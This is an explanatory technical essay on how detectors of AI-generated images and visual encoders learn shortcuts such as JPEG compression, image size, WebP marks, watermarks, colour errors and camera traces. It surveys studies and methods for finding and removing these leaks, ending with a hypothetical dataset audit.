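Stable Diffusion may have learned to imitate the processing marks in its training photographs, including how these marks vary with the subject. If product pictures on the web tend to be heavily compressed, for example, a generated picture of a product might have marks that look like heavy compression, even when the developer saves it at high quality. Using generated images would then be an unreliable way to remove compression shortcuts.

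This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Training a network on images saved at only one JPEG setting does not teach it to ignore the effects of other settings. Its embeddings could therefore change when the test images are compressed differently, even if the generated images contained no imitated compression marks. The same applies to resizing. A more direct test would look for compression marks in the generated images before they are saved as JPEGs and check whether the marks differ between classes.

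## Do detectors of AI-generated images learn compression instead of generation?

A detector of AI-generated images labels pictures as real or generated. The training images for the two labels have to come from different sources, so their files often differ too. Photographs come from the web, mostly as JPEG files of many shapes and sizes. Generated images come straight from a program that produces one or a few fixed sizes, and developers usually save them as PNG files, which lose no detail. A network trained on such a dataset can tell the labels apart by traces of compression and image size, and several well-known detectors have partly learned to do so.

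### Compression and size in GenImage

GenImage, a large benchmark for these detectors, takes its photographs from ImageNet. Its generated images come from eight generators that were given ImageNet's classes, so the real and generated images show similar objects. But Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues pointed out in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that most of the photographs are JPEGs of quality 96, while all the generated images are PNGs. They found the same mismatch in five other datasets. The builders of one had re-saved the photographs as PNGs, but the JPEG artefacts remained.

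The sizes differ too, so resizing to ResNet-50's 224 by 224 pixels leaves different marks on images from different sources.

| Source | Original width (pixels) | Width after resizing, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | 175% |
| GLIDE, ADM, VQDM | 256 | 88% |
| Typical ImageNet photograph | About 450 | About 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | 512 | 44% |
| Midjourney | 1,024 | 22% |

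Grommelt and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the eight image generators and tested each detector on images from all eight. When they compressed the generated test images, accuracy fell sharply, even at quality 95, because the detectors labelled many of these images real. The drop alone does not prove that the detectors used compression as a cue, since compression may also destroy the traces a generator leaves.

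They therefore repeated the test on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no traces of a generator. The detector trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.45% of them real. Compressing the photographs raised that share to 94.84% at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60.

To test whether the detectors relied on image size, they checked which photographs each one mistook for generated images. The BigGAN detector made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, close to the 128 pixels of BigGAN's images, and the Midjourney detector made more mistakes on large ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because Stable Diffusion's images are about as large as most of the photographs.

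### Matching the two classes

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on images without the difference in compression. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed an equal number of generated images at the same quality. The table gives accuracy averaged over all combinations of training and test generators.

| Quality of the compressed test images | Original training set | Matched training set |
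|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so even light compression made the original detectors almost useless. At quality 60 the matched detectors were not much better than guessing either, which suggests that strong compression also destroys much of the legitimate evidence that an image was generated.

To control for image size, they used only the three generators that produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, together with photographs measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side. They balanced the labels within each ImageNet class and cropped every training image to the same size before resizing. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose by 11.06 points to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and by 11.74 points to 85.83% for Swin-T, a small transformer, even though the number of training images fell from about 320,000 to 75,000.

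One result got worse after the matching, with detectors trained on Stable Diffusion losing about 7 points on Wukong. Images from the two generators are the same size, so some of the detectors' earlier success had probably come from size.

It is unclear how much each change contributed to the gain. Matching compression alone improved accuracy on other generators only slightly, and the second step changed the cropping and the balance of content as well as the size.

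Even a marginal improvement is surprising, because the JPEG cue is the same for all eight generators and should have helped the original detectors on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that a detector might learn to distinguish real compression marks from one generator's imitation of them, which would not help it with other generators.

According to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), compressing GenImage's generated images at quality 96 is now an established way to test detectors. Without this step, robustness tests can give absurd results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to work better after heavy compression. About half of this improvement disappeared once all the images had the same format, and nearly all the rest came from BigGAN's small images.

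### WebP as a sign of a real photograph

Giving real and generated images the same file format does not remove marks that an earlier format left in the pixels. Corvi and colleagues trained a widely used detector on photographs from two collections, COCO and LSUN, and on images from a latent diffusion model, the type of program that includes Stable Diffusion. Rajan and Lee (2025) explain in *Stay-Positive* that LSUN's builders had compressed their photographs with WebP, another lossy web format, before saving them as PNG files. The generated images had no WebP marks, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of a real photograph. A later detector by Rajan and colleagues, trained on the same photographs, did the same.

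Rajan and Lee traced this to LSUN by training one detector with its photographs and one without. They tested both on 500 other photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, and applied WebP compression only to the generated images. As compression increased, the detector trained with LSUN became worse at telling the photographs from the generated images, and the detector trained without LSUN was less affected. But developers often do not know that a collection's history is a problem, so they have no reason to leave it out.

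*Stay-Positive* therefore tries to make a detector ignore every sign of a real photograph, including signs that nobody has identified. The last layer of a typical detector computes the probability that an image is generated as

$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i+b\Big)$$

where h<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly feature i is present and is never negative, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. A feature with a positive weight w<sub>i</sub> is evidence of generation, and one with a negative weight is evidence of a real photograph. Rajan and Lee keep the trained features and retrain only this layer, replacing any negative weight with zero.

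Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator's trace adds 3 to the total, WebP marks subtract 4, and b is −1. A generated image without WebP marks has a total of 2 and a probability of 88%. With WebP marks, the total falls to −2 and the probability to 12%. If the weight for WebP becomes zero and the others stay the same, the probability is 88% with or without WebP marks.

Rajan and Lee report that retraining made both detectors much more robust to WebP, and Corvi and colleagues' detector more robust to shrinking. Retraining also helped detect images from newer generators. Older latent diffusion models blur fine details such as text, so Corvi and colleagues' detector had apparently learned to associate features of sharper images with photographs. FLUX, a newer generator, reproduces fine detail better, and its images contained more of the features that the detector associated with photographs.

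The constraint works in only one direction. If the generated images had carried the WebP marks instead, the weight for those marks would have been positive and the method would have kept it. A network can also represent the absence of a mark as a feature. Rajan and Lee suspect that this happened when they constrained the whole network during training, which made it worse at recognising photographs. Retraining only the last layer cannot remove such a feature if the network has already learned it.

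### Making both labels from the same photograph

Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, tried to remove the unwanted differences between real and generated images in the training set. A latent diffusion model has an encoder E, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder D, which turns the grid back into pixels. To generate an image, the program builds a new grid from random noise and passes it through the decoder, so every image it makes has traces of the decoder.

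They passed each photograph x through the encoder and decoder without the generating step in between:

$$x_{\text{generated}}=D(E(x))$$

The reconstruction has the same subject, size and shape as the photograph, but it also contains traces left by the decoder. In a stricter version, each photograph and its reconstruction also appeared together during training, with identical crops.

Corvi and colleagues' training set was less well matched. All its generated images measured 256 by 256 pixels, while many of its photographs were larger. The training software resized random crops to 256 by 256, so it only ever enlarged crops of generated images but often shrank crops of photographs. The resulting detector treated shrinking as a sign of a photograph and enlargement as a sign of generation. The aligned detectors were much less affected.

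The table compares how often the detectors gave the right label. "Processed" images had undergone random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes. Playground is another latent diffusion model.

| Test images | Corvi and colleagues | Aligned | Aligned, with matching crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, processed | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, processed | 77.8% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
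| Playground, unprocessed | 82.1% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Playground, processed | 24.3% | 61.3% | 76.4% |
| FLUX, unprocessed | 3.2% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

The aligned detectors still miss most FLUX images, probably because FLUX has a very different decoder. Removing a file shortcut does not help a detector recognise a trace that was missing from its training data.

In another experiment, the team replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract pictures made by short graphics programs. A detector trained only on these pictures and their reconstructions recognised over 98% of unprocessed images from each of six generators, but labelled only 85% of photographs correctly. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can learn the decoder's traces without relying on content.

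Alignment does not remove every unwanted difference. The reconstructions did not inherit the WebP marks in LSUN's photographs, so each pair differed in those marks as well as in the decoder's traces. The aligned detectors still treated WebP as a sign of a real photograph, while the detector trained on abstract pictures was much less sensitive to it. According to *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025), a later method called Dual Data Alignment matches fine frequency patterns as well as pixels, but detectors can still overfit to unidentified shortcuts.

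### When sensitivity to fine traces helps

Compression marks are irrelevant to whether a picture shows a carton. Detecting generated images is harder, because a generator's traces can be as faint as compression marks and may look like them. An encoder that discards all fine detail would therefore also discard evidence that an image was generated.

Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to processing traces can help with detection. They had trained networks on images with planted links between JPEG settings and object classes, and they used a nearest-neighbour classifier on the networks' embeddings to label images as real or generated. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet files averaged 57.3% accuracy over 19 test sets, where guessing gives 50%. They report that the networks trained with strong planted links did noticeably better, although accuracy on images from the generator DALL-E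 stayed between 57.4% and 57.5%.

They conclude that sensitivity to processing traces partly explains why CLIP's embeddings work well for detecting generated images. But the test followed a method by Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset, according to Grommelt and colleagues' overview, contains JPEG photographs and PNG generated images. Unless the testers equalised the formats first, a network sensitive to JPEG settings could do better by detecting which images were JPEGs. The result may therefore reflect both better detection of generators and the shortcut that Grommelt and colleagues described.

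### Telling a generator's trace from a file's history

Generators leave traces in a picture as they make it, while compression and resizing can leave marks on any picture afterwards. Researchers can separate the effects of the two on a detector by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Grommelt and colleagues compressed genuine photographs of faces, which changed only their processing history. Rajan and colleagues paired photographs with reconstructions, so that the images in each pair differed mainly in origin.

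Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, proposed a test for detectors that are already trained. If C(x) is the probability a detector gives that image x is generated, and T is a change such as compression, the score shift is

$$\Delta_T(x)=C(T(x))-C(x)$$

The change in the detector's score after compression is averaged separately over photographs and generated images. If compression merely hides the evidence, both groups should move towards 0.5 by similar amounts but in opposite directions, so the averages should cancel out. If both groups move towards the same label, the detector is biased.

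To show this, they trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching FLUX images, and measured the average shift in the detectors' output over a range of JPEG qualities. Positive numbers mean a shift towards "generated".

| Compression during training | Shift for photographs | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random, for both labels | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 |
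| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 |

The second and third detectors are clearly biased in opposite directions, but they had similar results on an ordinary robustness test, which compresses images with both labels equally and reports only accuracy. Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors and found that common types of processing strongly affected several of them.

The rule that the two shifts should cancel can give a false alarm. A detector might look only for a generator's traces and label everything else real, as *Stay-Positive* intends. If compression destroys those traces, the scores for generated images might fall from 0.95 to 0.50 while those for photographs stay at 0.05. The shifts then add up to −0.45, although the detector has not learned a compression shortcut. A shift in the scores for photographs is better evidence of a shortcut, because photographs have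 no generator's traces to lose.

Converting photographs and generated images to the same format can create a new cue. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset in which the photographs were WebP files and the generated images were JPEGs. If its builders had converted everything to WebP and then to JPEG, the generated images would have had two JPEG compressions on the same grid of 8 by 8 blocks, while the photographs would not. A detector could then have learned to label images as generated when they had this aligned double compression.

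Some marks are hard to classify as either traces of generation or traces of file history. If a generator reproduces the compression marks in its training photographs, the marks come from the generator but look like the effects of file compression. Many generators also enlarge images internally, which creates patterns between neighbouring pixels similar to those left by ordinary resizing. Such patterns may be valid evidence of generation, but they will be unreliable if ordinary photographs often have them too.

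### Benchmarks in 2026

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 126,600 images from 26 recent generators with an equal number of photographs of similar subjects. They saved all the images as JPEGs and removed the metadata. They then tested 15 published detectors as released. Ten of them labelled over 90% of the photographs correctly but missed over 90% of the generated images.

A detector that had learned "JPEG means real" would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned only the traces of older generators, and the benchmark results don't show which explanation is right. After retraining on 12,660 of the benchmark's images, the best two published designs reached 87.1%, so usable evidence remains after uniform compression. Some of this evidence may still come from earlier compression, because the photographs had probably been compressed before and many of the generated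 images had not.

Test sets with unmatched compression also remain in use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined one in which all the photographs shared one table of JPEG step sizes and all the generated faces shared another. A program could tell the photographs from the generated faces using only the file headers. It is therefore unclear how much of one detector's almost perfect score on this set came from recognising generated faces.

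### Provenance watermarks

Companies have begun to add invisible watermarks to generated images so that others can identify them later. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a system in which one network adds the watermark after generation and another detects it. If the training set for a detector of AI-generated images includes watermarked images, the detector can learn to use the watermark as a cue for "generated".

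*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in 36 of 200 images from GPT-Image-2 and in none of the non-AI images. At these rates, a detector that labelled only watermarked images as generated would be right 59% of the time on a balanced dataset. The watermark would be a strong cue, but the detector would need other evidence for the 82% of generated images in which no watermark was found. That share should fall as companies watermark more of their output.

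In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) showed that detectors of synthetic speech learn this kind of shortcut. They trained two detectors on the same recordings, but watermarked all the synthetic speech for one of them. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech as fake.

| Watermarked test recordings | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
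|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The second detector looks excellent as long as the test set links watermarks to labels the same way the training set does. At its normal setting, it flagged 58% of watermarked real recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the first detector. When Müller and Debus retrained it with watermarked and unwatermarked copies of every recording, its error rate on recordings without watermarks fell to 14.4%.

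A commercial detector was also affected, though much less. It flagged 4 of 100 real recordings as fake without the watermark and 13 with it. Its vendor confirmed that the training data included much speech with this watermark. The detector still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without the watermark, so it must also have learned other cues.

There seems to be no published experiment showing the same training effect for images. Grommelt and colleagues warned in 2024 that hidden marks from generators could become a cue, but they did not test this. *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* (2024) found that watermarks made most image detectors miss more fakes. This is the opposite of the audio result, but it concerns how watermarks affect existing detectors, not what detectors learn from watermarked training images.

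*RobustSora* (2025) provides some evidence from video. It tested ten detectors after removing watermarks from generated videos or adding them to real ones. Accuracy changed by 6.6 points on average, and a control that edited the videos without touching the watermarks accounted for at most 2 points. Training designed to reduce reliance on watermarks recovered 3 to 4 points. But according to Müller and Debus, these were visible logos, so the result does not show that an image detector would learn an invisible mark such as SynthID.

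## Can colour conversion and lighting give a label away?

Shrinking an image can destroy its compression marks, but colour errors and lighting changes survive much better because they can alter the whole picture. In experiments, camera traces were present in the embeddings of visual encoders and interfered with recognition. The mechanism by which colour conversion can give a label away is established, but how often this happens in real datasets is unknown.

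### Four colour errors

Most images on the web use the sRGB colour space. Many cameras can also save in Adobe RGB, which covers a wider range of colours, and attach a profile that identifies the colour space. The pure red that sRGB stores as (255, 0, 0) is about (219, 0, 0) in Adobe RGB. A program that ignores the profile treats those numbers as sRGB, so it shows a darker red and the whole photograph looks slightly faded.

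Files meant for printing often use CMYK, which records amounts of cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. Higher CMYK values mean a darker colour, whereas higher RGB values mean a lighter one. If a program reads the first three ink values as red, green and blue, white areas turn black and the picture looks like a photographic negative. Some software stores the ink values inverted, so that higher numbers mean less ink. The same mistake then gives roughly the right hues, but the shadows look too pale because the black ink is left out.

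Programs can also order the colour channels differently. OpenCV, a popular image library, puts blue first, while most other software uses red first. If a programmer forgets to reorder the channels, tomatoes look blue and skies look orange, but greys look normal.

The fourth error comes from video, which usually stores black as brightness 16 and white as 235. Software should stretch each brightness value Y to the full range of 0 to 255:

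$$Y_{\text{full}}=\frac{255}{219}\,(Y-16)$$

If the conversion software doesn't expand brightness values from the 16–235 range to 0–255, black stays at 16 and looks dark grey, while white stays at 235 and looks light grey. The difference between them shrinks from 255 levels to 219, so contrast falls to 86% of its correct value.

### When a colour error becomes a label cue

A colour error becomes a label cue if the images for one label were collected or processed differently from the rest. If the same error affects every image, it doesn't help predict the label, although a network trained only on blue tomatoes has trouble recognising red ones.

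In a made-up example, a team takes 1,000 fox pictures from misread video and 1,000 dog pictures from ordinary photographs. None of the fox pictures has a pixel below 16, but 90% of the dog pictures do. The rule "no pixel below 16 means fox" correctly labels all the foxes and 900 of the dogs, or 95% of the images.

Correct conversion also leaves a trace, though a weaker one. It spreads 220 brightness levels over 256, so 36 levels never occur in neutral grey areas. Resizing usually fills these gaps by averaging neighbouring pixels.

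Running the same software on every file can affect some files differently from others. Pillow, the usual image library for Python, ignores colour profiles unless the programmer writes code to apply them. This produces the wrong colours only for images in Adobe RGB or another unusual colour space. If wildlife photographers use Adobe RGB more often than people selling kettles, the animal images will be slightly duller than the kettle images, and a network could use that difference as a label cue. The example assumes a difference in photographers' habits, which is a guess.

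*Cleaning the Imagenet Dataset, collected notes* (2016) counts 22 CMYK files among ImageNet's more than a million images and warns that many programs have trouble reading them. An error that stops the program is fairly safe, because someone has to fix the file. Silent errors are worse, and some seem to have occurred with ImageNet. The release notes for the version prepared for users of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mention a correction to the colours of about 12 CMYK images.

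Twenty-two files are about one in 58,000, far too few to affect overall accuracy. They could still matter within a class, since Yang and colleagues found that three training images with a strong artificial pattern can be enough to link the pattern to a class. For that to happen here, several of the files would have to belong to one class and share a conspicuous colour error. The first condition is quick to check, because a conversion script by the GitHub user dalgu90 lists the files by path, and each path includes a class code.

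Repairing such files can add compression artefacts. datadings, a package that prepares image datasets, recompresses ImageNet files that its usual JPEG decoder cannot read. If most images of one label needed this repair, the artefacts could reveal the label even after the colours were corrected.

None of this shows that a colour error has given away a label in a real dataset. A network could almost certainly use such an error, because Marty and colleagues' networks used ink colour as a shortcut for sorting digits. Someone would have to count conversion errors by label in many datasets to know how common the problem is.

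### What camera settings do to a picture

Camera settings are more likely than colour errors to vary with the label, because photographers and automatic cameras adjust them to suit the subject.

| Setting | What it controls | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | How long light reaches the sensor | Motion blur in long exposures |
| Aperture | The width of the lens opening | Blurred background with a wide opening |
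| ISO speed | The sensor's sensitivity to light | Noise at high sensitivity |
| Focal length | The distance from lens to sensor | A narrower view at long focal lengths |

The average brightness of a picture is a poor guide to these settings. An exposure of 1/1,000 of a second collects about 3% as much light as one of 1/30 of a second, if the scene and lens opening are the same. But someone photographing a bird in flight probably has sunlight, and the camera can raise the ISO speed, so the picture may be as bright as one of a kitchen taken with the longer exposure. Any trace of the exposure time is then more likely to be in the blur and noise.

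### Can an encoder identify the camera?

Ramos and colleagues tested this with FlickrExif, a collection of 356,459 Flickr photographs that still had their Exif metadata. They took at most ten images per user per month and put different photographers in the training and test sets, so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a particular person's pictures.

The classifier could still succeed by recognising content. If most photographs at long focal lengths show birds, for example, it can predict the focal length by recognising birds. To prevent this, the team covered the central 95% of each image, leaving a strip about three pixels wide around the edge of a 224-pixel square. The encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet's objects from this strip.

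Accuracy at predicting camera settings was still well above chance. The clearest figures are for the camera's manufacturer, where guessing among nine options would give 11.1% accuracy. Every encoder trained on captions led to more than 20%, and some to more than 30%. Some encoders trained on class labels did not reach 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. The three types of encoder differed less here than they did for compression and sharpening.

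An accuracy of 30% is impressive for such a thin strip, but it is unclear which trace the classifiers used. Manufacturers use different lenses and sensors, and their cameras sharpen and compress images differently. Kodak cameras are also mostly older than Apple phones, so a classifier that correctly predicts "Apple" may have detected processing that is typical of recent phones in general.

Accuracy was higher without the mask. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign that camera settings are correlated with content. That may well be right, but the unmasked images also contain about 20 times as many pixels with camera noise and processing marks, which could also explain the higher accuracy, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

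They also used ImageNet-ES, for which other researchers had rephotographed ImageNet pictures under different camera settings and lighting. Classifiers predicted exposure time, aperture and ISO speed well above chance with every type of encoder. The settings were more extreme than in FlickrExif, with ISO speeds up to 12,800 instead of 3,200, so some of the differences may have been easy to see.

### The same scene with two cameras

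Camera traces can also affect which images are close together in an encoder's embeddings. In FlickrExif, 70.0% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP encoder's embeddings came from the same type of camera, phone or non-phone. For a vision transformer trained on class labels, the figure was 53.1%. But people use phones and larger cameras to photograph different things, so content could account for part of this.

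Ramos and colleagues ruled out that explanation by taking photographs themselves. Their PairCams dataset has 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same object or scene from the same angle in the same conditions. One photograph came from a smartphone, usually released in 2018 or later, and the other from a digital camera released in 2014 or earlier. They used no flash and left exposure and white balance on automatic.

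They then used each photograph as a query and searched for its partner, which was always taken with the other type of camera. In one version of the test, all the wrong answers came from the query's type of camera, and in the other they all came from the partner's type. An encoder that ignored the camera would do equally well in both versions.

Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers shared the query's type of camera, and the difference was largest for encoders trained on captions. One encoder was nearly perfect in the easier version, but in more than 15% of searches in the harder one, it ranked a different scene from a similar camera above the same scene from a different camera. Stojnić and colleagues measured a smaller difference, 3.5 points, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

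PairCams is the best evidence that camera traces interfere with recognition, because the images in each pair show the same content. It is weaker evidence about what causes the interference, because recent phones differ from older cameras in lenses, sensors, resolution and automatic processing, and the experiment varied all of these together.

### Camera settings and captions in LAION

A camera trace can become a label cue only if it also varies with the label. Stojnić and colleagues looked for such variation in about 40 million images with Exif metadata from Re-LAION-2B, a later release of the LAION data. They grouped similar captions into 6,238 topics and used these as labels.

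Exposure time differed clearly between photos of birds and kitchens, and aperture between photos of weddings and eyewear. Stojnić and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate large differences, so the pairs don't show how much typical topics differ. Many websites remove Exif metadata, so images that still have it may also be unusual.

To test whether links between camera settings and image topic affect training, researchers made three subsets of 6.4 million images each. They combined camera manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed into one setting and measured its association with topic using Cramér's V.

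| Subset | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | Only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings | 0.396 |
| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | Equal numbers from each topic within a combination of settings | 0.166 |

The natural value of 0.255 is not directly comparable with the 0.047 for JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet-1k, because the two come from very different tables. With 6,238 topics and 6.4 million images, chance alone would give a V of at least 0.03, and more if there were more combinations of settings than topics. Most of the 0.255 must therefore reflect a real link. Some of that link may come from websites or photographers that supplied many pictures of one subject taken with one camera.

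Stojnić and colleagues then trained encoders on each subset in the same way as CLIP. In the PairCams test, the type of camera consistently interfered more with encoders trained with the stronger link, and tended to interfere less with those trained with the weaker link. Encoders trained with the weaker link recognised ImageNet classes best, and those trained with the stronger link did worst. The pattern was similar for three network designs.

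Metadata prediction gave less conclusive results. If encoders learn camera traces because they help to match images with captions, a stronger link should make the settings easier to predict from the embeddings. Prediction and distraction rose together in the experiment with planted JPEG links, but here only distraction changed consistently. Stojnić and colleagues consider distraction the more important measure, which is reasonable if the concern is errors, but the mixed result weakens the case that the encoders learned more about the camera.

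The subsets also differ in content because each combination of settings keeps only 40 topics. This difference could reduce the encoder's ability to recognise ImageNet classes regardless of any camera trace. Popular topics remained popular in all three subsets, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Camera traces might also more easily mislead an encoder that recognises scenes less well. The experiment supports the shortcut explanation, but the JPEG experiment is stronger evidence because its photographs and labels were the same in every version.

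### Predicting social labels from colour

Average colour can help predict a label even when the files have no known fault. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined photographs of people in COCO and OpenImages, two large image collections. The gender labels came from captions or annotators' impressions. To find out where the datasets differed by gender, they reduced each photograph to its average red, green and blue values and trained a simple classifier on these three numbers.

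Colour was a weak cue. A classifier using the three colour values had an AUC of 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on OpenImages, while a network that saw the whole image reached 93.4% on COCO. AUC is the share of pairs, with one image from each label, that the classifier ranks in the right order, and guessing gives 50%. If the scores for the two labels follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 58% corresponds to about 56% accuracy on a balanced dataset.

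Brightness seems to have contributed very little. On COCO images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, networks reached an AUC of 61.9% in colour but only 51.9% in greyscale. The cue was mainly in the hues, so this result is poor evidence for a lighting shortcut.

The result is also poor evidence for a colour-conversion shortcut. Meister and colleagues think the likely reason for it is that many images labelled "male" show grassy sports fields, while many labelled "female" are close-ups of people with lighter skin. The grass was part of the scene, so a different camera would have recorded it too. The result does show that a network can use a small difference in average colour, whatever its origin.

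In a more controversial example, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in 2017 that a neural network could predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites. He added a model that received only heavily blurred images, which kept the main colours of the face and its immediate background.

| What the model used | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
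|---|---|---|
| Sharp face images | 68% | 77% |
| Positions and shapes of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred face images | 63% | 72% |

The model given blurred images scored within five points of the one given sharp images, so a model can score well without seeing the details of a face. This does not prove that the model given sharp images relied on colour, because colour and facial features may carry much of the same information.

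The colours could reflect skin tone, make-up, the room, the lighting or the way a website processes its pictures. Leuner did not limit the dataset by race or country. He also did not disclose the websites, so outsiders can't check whether the two groups' photographs came from different sources. Image quality may be another cue. A 2017 New York Times article, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, reports that a researcher named Cox found that gay people tended to post higher-quality photographs on dating profiles.

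Wang and Kosinski interpreted their results as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered other explanations, which Leuner summarises. Glasses, facial hair and make-up differed between the groups. The camera angle can also change the apparent shape of a face, for instance by making the chin look larger and the nose shorter. The critics surveyed people about their grooming and lifestyle, and eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUC of 70%, compared with 71% for Wang and Kosinski's network using one photograph.

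Leuner tested some of these explanations. Head angle was not correlated with sexual orientation in his data, and the models still worked after he controlled for facial hair and glasses. They also gave the same predictions for portraits in which the critics had changed their own appearance to fit gay and straight stereotypes, though that test involved very few people. The cues that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed therefore don't seem to explain all of Leuner's results. He leaves open how much comes from face shape and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

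Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that studies of this kind remove the context from a social phenomenon. This objection also applies to the colour result. A link between colour and sexual orientation on certain dating sites may depend on how people present themselves there and may disappear in passport photographs.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

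The best-known story about lighting as a shortcut is probably untrue. In a typical version, researchers train a neural network for the US Army to find tanks hidden among trees. The network labels all the test photographs correctly but does no better than guessing on a new set. Someone notices that the original photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days.

Branwen collected many versions of the tank story and found that they contradict each other on almost every detail. In some, the pictures with tanks are sunny. In others, the difference is the time of day, or two rolls of film developed differently. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and no version leads to a report of the original experiment.

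Even early printed versions of the tank story differ on whether it happened. In 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend" in an article, but Hubert Dreyfus told it without that word in a book from the same year. Jeff Kaufman, who also tried to trace the story, discusses both versions in *Detecting Tanks*.

The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

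Branwen thinks the talk may have been about research by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Secrecy would explain why no correction followed, but the connection to Fredkin's question is Branwen's inference.

Kanal and Randall's system would have been a poor candidate for this mistake. It first applied a Laplacian, an operation that compares each pixel with its neighbours. In a simple form, for a pixel p with four neighbours,

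$$L=4p-(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4)$$

If every pixel in a picture becomes 20 levels brighter, the first term and the sum in brackets both rise by 80, so L stays the same. L therefore removes a uniform difference in brightness, though it would keep the edges of shadows. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have had similar lighting anyway. His conclusion that the failure probably never happened is convincing, although the lack of a source cannot prove it.

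Branwen also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this exact mistake, because developers often vary the brightness and colour of training images at random and usually start from a network that has already learned about shapes from other pictures. This is a good argument about overall brightness but a less reassuring one about colour. Meister and colleagues' networks had also been trained on ImageNet first, and they still reached AUCs of 59.2% and 63.9% on images of 7 by 7 pixels. Those images contained little besides colour, so the networks had no better cue to use.

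Some of the real cases in Branwen's essay resemble the story more closely than he suggests. Wu and Zhang claimed in 2016 that a network could identify criminals from ID photographs. The criminals' pictures were government-issued, while most of the others came from organisations such as law firms, which took them for their websites, so differences in lighting, camera or processing could have predicted the label. Branwen is highly sceptical of the result for this reason, but knows of no direct replication that tested it.

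The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described a similar mistake in his project on recognising 54 classes of insects. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box contained a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Moving a lamp between sessions could have given the classes away in the same way. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the photographs, even without knowing what might go wrong.

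## How can a dataset be checked for leaked artefacts?

Dietterich's advice to take photographs in random order only helps before the dataset is collected. Anyone with a finished dataset has to look for leaks in it. The easiest way to start is by reading the files, which requires no trained model. Other checks involve training, image editing or human judgement, but they show more about how a leak affects a model's output.

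A hypothetical audit shows how the first three checks work. A team has scraped 1,000 photographs of kettles and 1,000 of teapots to train a classifier to tell them apart.

### Counting file properties by label

A script can record each image's source site, file format, dimensions, JPEG quantisation table, colour profile and Exif tags, and count how often each value occurs under each label. "Missing" should count as a value too, because some websites remove Exif tags and others keep them.

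The team did not save the web addresses, so it cannot count the images by site. But 600 of the kettle images are exactly 800 pixels wide, compared with 200 of the teapot images, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.41. To see how large V would be by chance, the team shuffles the labels 1,000 times and recalculates V each time. These values average about 0.02 and rarely exceed 0.07, so chance can't explain the link between width and label.

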